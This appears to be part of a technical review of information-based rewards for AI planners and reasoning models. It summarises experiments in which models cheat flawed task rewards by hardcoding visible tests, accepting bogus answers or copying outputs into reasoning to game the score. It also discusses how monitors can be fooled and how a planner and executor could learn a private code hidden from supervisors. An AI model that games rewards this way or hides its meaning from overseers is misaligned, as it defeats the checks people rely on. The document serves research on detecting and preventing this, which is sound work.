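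Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, built the defence into the score itself. Their teacher model sees a problem $q$ and its solution $s$, and writes an explanation $e$ for a student model. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r=\ln\pi_S(s\mid q,e)-\lambda\,D\big(\pi_T(e\mid q,s)\,\big\|\,\pi_S(e\mid q)\big)$$

The first term is the student's log-probability of the solution, which the teacher could maximise by repeating the solution in its explanation. The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that compares the two models' probabilities at each word of the explanation. Only the teacher is given the solution, so the penalty is large for words that are likely only when the solution is given.

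Cetin and colleagues then trained students on the finished explanations. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 39.2% to 49.5%. Training on explanations from a teacher that had learned without the penalty instead lowered the average from 39.2% to 34.1%. It is unclear from the averages whether that teacher was actually repeating solutions.

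A similar penalty on plans would have the unwanted side effect of heavily penalizing "B first", because the executor expects to open A, while barely penalizing a restating plan. The planner could reduce the penalty by giving its evidence before its instruction, for example by pointing out that only record B lists the disputed card.

Han and colleagues use a leakage check instead. Their quality model grades plans for programming problems on five criteria, one of which is whether the plan avoids giving away the finished program. A plan that gives it away gets a lower quality score but can still earn a reward. Suppose the executor solves a problem a third of the time without a plan. Under TraceLift's reward, a plan with a quality score of 0.9 that raises this to two thirds earns 0.48 on average. A plan that contains the whole program, and so raises success to 100%, earns 0.73 even if the leak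 cuts its quality score to 0.7.

The criteria for mathematics don't include leakage. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the task is to evaluate 99² + 99 + 1, and the trained planner gives the answer, 9,901, in its plan, so the executor only has to copy it. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the trained Qwen2.5-7B planner solved 70.2% of problems alone and 69.2% with the executor, so the executor apparently contributed nothing.

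*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), another study of AI tutors, uses a stricter check. The tutor is rewarded for the student's improvement only if everything it said was correct and it didn't hand over the solution. Otherwise it gets a fixed penalty. Handing over the solution includes leaving the student only trivial work, so "2+3=?" would count. Under this rule, the plan containing the whole program would get the penalty however much it helped. But an executor, unlike a student, usually isn't supposed to learn anything, so if developers only want the task done, forbidding dictated actions could lower the success rate for no benefit.

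### Irrelevant choices and unusual actions

Suppose the support agent can close a ticket with any of eight equivalent reply templates, and picks each equally often when it has no plan. If the executor obeys, a plan that names one template gains ln 8 = 2.08 nats, nearly as much as "B first", although the choice makes no difference to the customer. A plan that specifies five such choices would gain 10.4 nats. The mutual information for one choice is also 2.08 nats if the planner picks the template at random, but zero if it always names the same one.

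Treating the eight templates as a single action before scoring would remove this credit. Measuring only the information about a property that matters, such as whether the agent issues a refund, would also remove it.

Likelihood gain also rewards a planner for prescribing actions that the executor would rarely take without the plan. For example, suppose the executor has a one in a thousand chance of deleting the customer's account by default. A plan that tells it to delete the account would gain 6.91 nats if the executor obeys.

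Training on mutual information removes the planner's incentive to keep prescribing the same odd action, but gives it an incentive to vary its plans. With three possible openings, mutual information is highest, at 1.10 nats, when the planner names each one a third of the time. If the answer is in A, varying the plans this way lowers the success rate from 85% to 33%.

A success term, which adds a reward for completing the task, makes such plans costly. It works only if the information reward isn't too large, so developers also need a cap. Suppose the answer is in record A, the executor always obeys, success is worth 1 point, and each nat of likelihood gain is worth another point:

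| Planner | Success rate | Average reward, no cap | Average reward, gain capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A first" | 100% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Arbitrary plans | 85% | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| Always "B first" | 0% | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Always some other opening | 0% | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The cap moves the best plan from the lowest reward to the highest, but the right cap depends on the measure. If the information reward were mutual information, always writing "A first" would earn only 1.00, because a fixed plan has no mutual information with the actions. Arbitrary plans would still earn 1.06. Removing the incentive to write them would require a cap below 0.15, the value of the success they give up.

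A success term discourages harmful plans but does little to keep plans meaningful. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to read playing cards from an image and combine the numbers to make 24, with a reward that depended only on the results of the models' actions. The thoughts the models wrote before acting soon became repetitive and stopped depending on the cards, a failure similar to template collapse. A larger model and twice as much training didn't prevent it.

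Wei and colleagues then added a judge model's score for each thought. This raised the average reward somewhat but didn't improve the success rate. Training the agent to imitate another model's corrections to each thought worked better. A single score for plan quality may likewise give a planner too little guidance.

### A code that only the executor understands

Likelihood gain and mutual information normally use the executor's own probabilities, so a plan can score well without making sense to anyone else. Suppose a planner and an executor learn during training that "check the blue folder" means "open record B". The phrase would have the same likelihood gain and uplift as a plain instruction, but a supervisor would learn nothing from it. The risk is probably greater when one model plays both roles.

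The defence is to have an independent reader, a model that takes no part in the training, predict the executor's actions with and without the plan. The planner earns a reward when the plan improves those predictions. Anwar and colleagues suggest this for reasoning but don't test it, and they expect it to make both estimation and training harder. When used for plans, it will also reward one that only restates what the executor would do anyway, if the reader couldn't already predict that behaviour.

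Si and colleagues' two executors are a weaker safeguard because both are versions of the same Llama model, so they might well understand the same code. They added the second one for a different reason, namely that a capable executor can succeed despite a poor plan.

### An executor that gets worse without a plan

A score that compares performance with and without a plan can rise because the baseline falls. Suppose an executor succeeds 70% of the time with a plan and 60% without one, an uplift of 10 points. If training lowers the success rate without a plan to 30%, the uplift becomes 40 points even though the plans are no better. Likelihood gain can rise in the same way. If the default probability of opening A falls from 0.85 to 0.20, and the plan "A first" still raises it to 0.91, the gain from opening A goes from 0.07 to 1.52 nats.

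This could happen without any attempt to game the score, because an executor that always has a plan during training gets no practice at working without one. Han et al. and Si et al. avoid the problem by freezing their executors while the planner learns. Developers who need to train both models could keep an untouched copy of the executor and use it to predict actions both with and without the plan.

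### Training on mutual information

Anwar and colleagues trained models on an information reward in three environments. A single model wrote both the reasoning and the output, so there was no frozen executor. The information reward is

$$R_{\text{info}}=\min(a\hat I,\;b)$$

where $\hat I$ is the group estimate of mutual information per token, $a$ sets its weight and $b$ is the cap. Each environment had a flaw in its task reward that allowed the model to cheat:

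- In MBPP, the programming task from the earlier monitor experiment, a program only had to pass the two visible tests.
- In BigMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
- In Lean4, the translation task, any statement that compiled earned the reward, even if it had nothing to do with the original.

Some runs also had a monitor reward, which the model earned by avoiding the monitor's suspicion. The results are averages over three training runs for MBPP and BigMath and two for Lean4. Coverage is a GPT-5.4-mini judge's rating, from 0 to 4, of how completely the reasoning explains the route to the output.

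| Environment and reward | Mutual information (nats per token) | Cheated | Genuinely solved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task only | 0.002 | 95.7% | 3.3% | 0.81 |
| MBPP, task and monitor | 0.004 | 72.0% | 25.4% | 1.67 |
| MBPP, task, monitor and information | 0.030 | 11.9% | 71.2% | 2.60 |
| BigMath, task only | −0.116 | 99.1% | 0.6% | 2.13 |
| BigMath, task and monitor | −0.160 | 96.9% | 1.4% | 3.27 |
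| BigMath, task, monitor and information | 0.069 | 1.3% | 19.0% | 3.33 |
| Lean4, task only | 0.019 | 85.1% | 13.6% | 0.98 |
| Lean4, task and monitor | 0.023 | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| Lean4, task, monitor and information | 0.059 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.47 |

Without the information reward, the reasoning often predicted the model's actions poorly. Adding the reward raised mutual information and sharply reduced cheating in all three environments. A different model, Gemma-4-12B, showed the same pattern on Lean4.

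The information reward accounts for only part of the increase in coverage. On MBPP, the monitor reward alone raised coverage from 0.81 to 1.67, about half of the full increase to 2.60. On BigMath, the monitor reward accounted for nearly all of the increase. Lean4 was the only case where almost all of the increase came from the information reward.

Anwar and colleagues also trained models on a corrected task reward that gave no credit for cheating. These models genuinely solved 78.3% of the MBPP problems, 23.6% of the BigMath problems and 34.1% of the Lean4 problems, more than the models trained with the information reward. Yet their mutual information was much lower, at 0.015, −0.011 and 0.019 respectively. The information reward helped compensate for a flawed task reward, but it pushed the mutual information estimate well above the level that genuine solutions produced.

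A model's reasoning can also be informative when it describes cheating. In one example from MBPP, the model trained with all three rewards wrote that it would hardcode the answers to the visible tests and then did so, which means its reasoning predicted the program very well.

The cap needed careful tuning. In tests on MBPP with a 3-billion-parameter model, a low cap didn't reliably prevent cheating, while a high one reduced genuine success, and many outputs became degenerate text that failed even the visible tests. In the main experiments, the caps took effect at about 0.025 nats per token on MBPP and 0.033 on the other two. All three final average scores were above those levels, so many outputs must have been more informative than the reward required.

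### Copying the output into the reasoning

The easiest way for a model to make its output predictable from its reasoning is to write the output in the reasoning first. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained with the information reward to models trained on the corrected task reward. On MBPP, neither model ever wrote its complete program in its reasoning. On BigMath, both usually stated the answer in their reasoning, and the model with the information reward did so slightly less often.

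On Lean4, the model trained with the information reward wrote out the complete output in its reasoning 53.0% of the time, compared with 0% for the model trained with the corrected task reward. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as drafting. The copied statement typically began 58% of the way through the reasoning and ended at 78%, so the model usually wrote more before giving its final output. It also corrected itself in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the task-reward model. Deleting the copied passages barely changed how accurately the monitor judged the reasoning, so copying doesn't explain why the monitor did better with the information reward.

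Drafting is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the reward. In about 95% of cases the model didn't correct itself, and the model that never wrote out a complete draft solved more problems. A draft that the model later repeats unchanged raises the information score whether or not it was useful. Lean4 also had the highest cap of the three, at 1 point, which equaled the reward for a statement that compiled.

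### Telling the model about the reward

These models may never have learned that copying could raise their reward. To test a model that was told how it would be rewarded, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one prompt, they told it that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In another, they described the information estimate and how to exploit it.

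| Reward and prompt | Accuracy | Information estimate | Two or more copies of the answer | Explicit gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, standard prompt | 81.6% | 0.0509 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Information, told that predictability earns reward | 91.3% | 0.0642 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Information, told how to exploit the estimate | 90.0% | 0.0578 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task only, standard prompt | 91.4% | 0.0389 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
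| Task only, told how to exploit the estimate | 89.8% | 0.0414 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models could plausibly game the reward but don't seem to. They cite the low rate of explicit gaming and argue that the prompts made no meaningful difference to the information estimate.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because a response counted as explicit gaming only if a judge model saw an intentional attempt to exploit the grading. A model that had simply learned to repeat its answer would not count, and the share of reasoning with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The study didn't test that prompt with the task reward alone, so the prompt itself may have caused some of the increase. For the more detailed prompt, the share was 2.0% with the task reward alone and 26.0% with the information reward, so the prompt alone can't explain the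 copying there.

Telling the model that predictability earns reward raised the information estimate by 0.0133. That isn't obviously negligible, since switching from the task reward to the information reward under the standard prompt raised it by only 0.0120. With one figure per condition, either difference could be due to chance. The 10-point gap in accuracy between the first two rows also suggests that results may vary a lot between runs.

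Anwar and colleagues' best argument is that the estimate compares each response with the others to the same question. If all 16 responses give the same answer, copying it into the reasoning adds nothing to the score, because the answer is equally predictable from every response's reasoning. But copying can still raise the score when the answers differ. Suppose eight responses answer C and eight answer D, and each piece of reasoning gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the other answer 0.20. Each answer's average probability across all 16 pieces of reasoning is 0.50, so each response scores ln(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 nats. If copying makes each answer certain given its own reasoning, the average stays at 0.50 and the score rises to ln(1/0.50) = 0.69 nats.

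To gain more than this, a model would have to vary its answers deliberately. Anwar and colleagues found no evidence of that, since the overlap between responses to the same question barely changed with the prompt. But varying the answer lowers accuracy on questions with one correct answer. Many agent tasks have several acceptable courses of action, so a planner could vary its plans without doing worse at the task, and this kind of variation is how arbitrary plans get high scores.

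All of these experiments used reasoning that a model wrote for itself, not plans for a separate executor. Counting copies would be less useful for plans, because a good plan often has to name the action. A test for planners would need to distinguish a helpful instruction from a script that only specifies the wording of an action the executor would have taken anyway.

### How six plans score on every measure

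The table assumes that the executor follows any plan it is given and, without a plan, opens record A by default. The useful and harmful plans are both "B first", but the answer is in B for the useful plan and in A for the harmful one. The action-dictating plan gives the exact text of every call in a successful course of action. Step credits use the executor's own action as the target.

| Plan | Likelihood gain | Information between plan and actions, given the task | Information between task and plan | Step credit | Removing or swapping the plan | Success uplift |
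|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating | Low: the action was already likely | Zero if the planner always writes it: the task determines the plan | High if the default varies between tasks: the plan varies with it | Low: there is little probability left to add | Removal has little effect, a swap has a large one: the executor obeys but didn't need this plan | Near zero: few actions change |
| Generic | Zero: the default stays the same | Zero if all its versions are generic: they lead to the same actions | Zero, unless it quotes the task: it would fit any ticket | Zero: no step changes the probabilities | Removal has no effect, a swap has a large one: only the new plan directs the executor | Usually zero, but a general reminder can prevent mistakes |
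| Arbitrary | High: each plan makes one action certain | High: the plan determines the action | Zero if the choice ignores the task | High: the step that names the action gets the credit | Removal has no effect on average, though single plans seem influential: the mix of actions stays the same | Zero on average: good and bad choices are as common as before |
| Action-dictating | Very high: even the wording earns credit | High if the scripts vary: each produces its own calls | High: the calls contain details of the task | High: each call gets the credit that remains | Both have large effects: the exact calls change | High if the executor would otherwise fail: it only has to copy |
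| Harmful | High: B was unlikely | Zero if the planner always writes it for this ticket, high if it varies | High if the wrong record depends on the ticket: the measure ignores correctness | High: the executor does open B | Removal has a large effect: the executor returns to A | Strongly negative: the executor opens the wrong record |
| Useful | High: B was unlikely | Zero if the planner always writes it for this ticket: no uncertainty remains | High if the planner names the record each ticket needs | High: the plan leads to B | Removal has a large effect: the executor returns to A | Strongly positive: the executor opens the right record |
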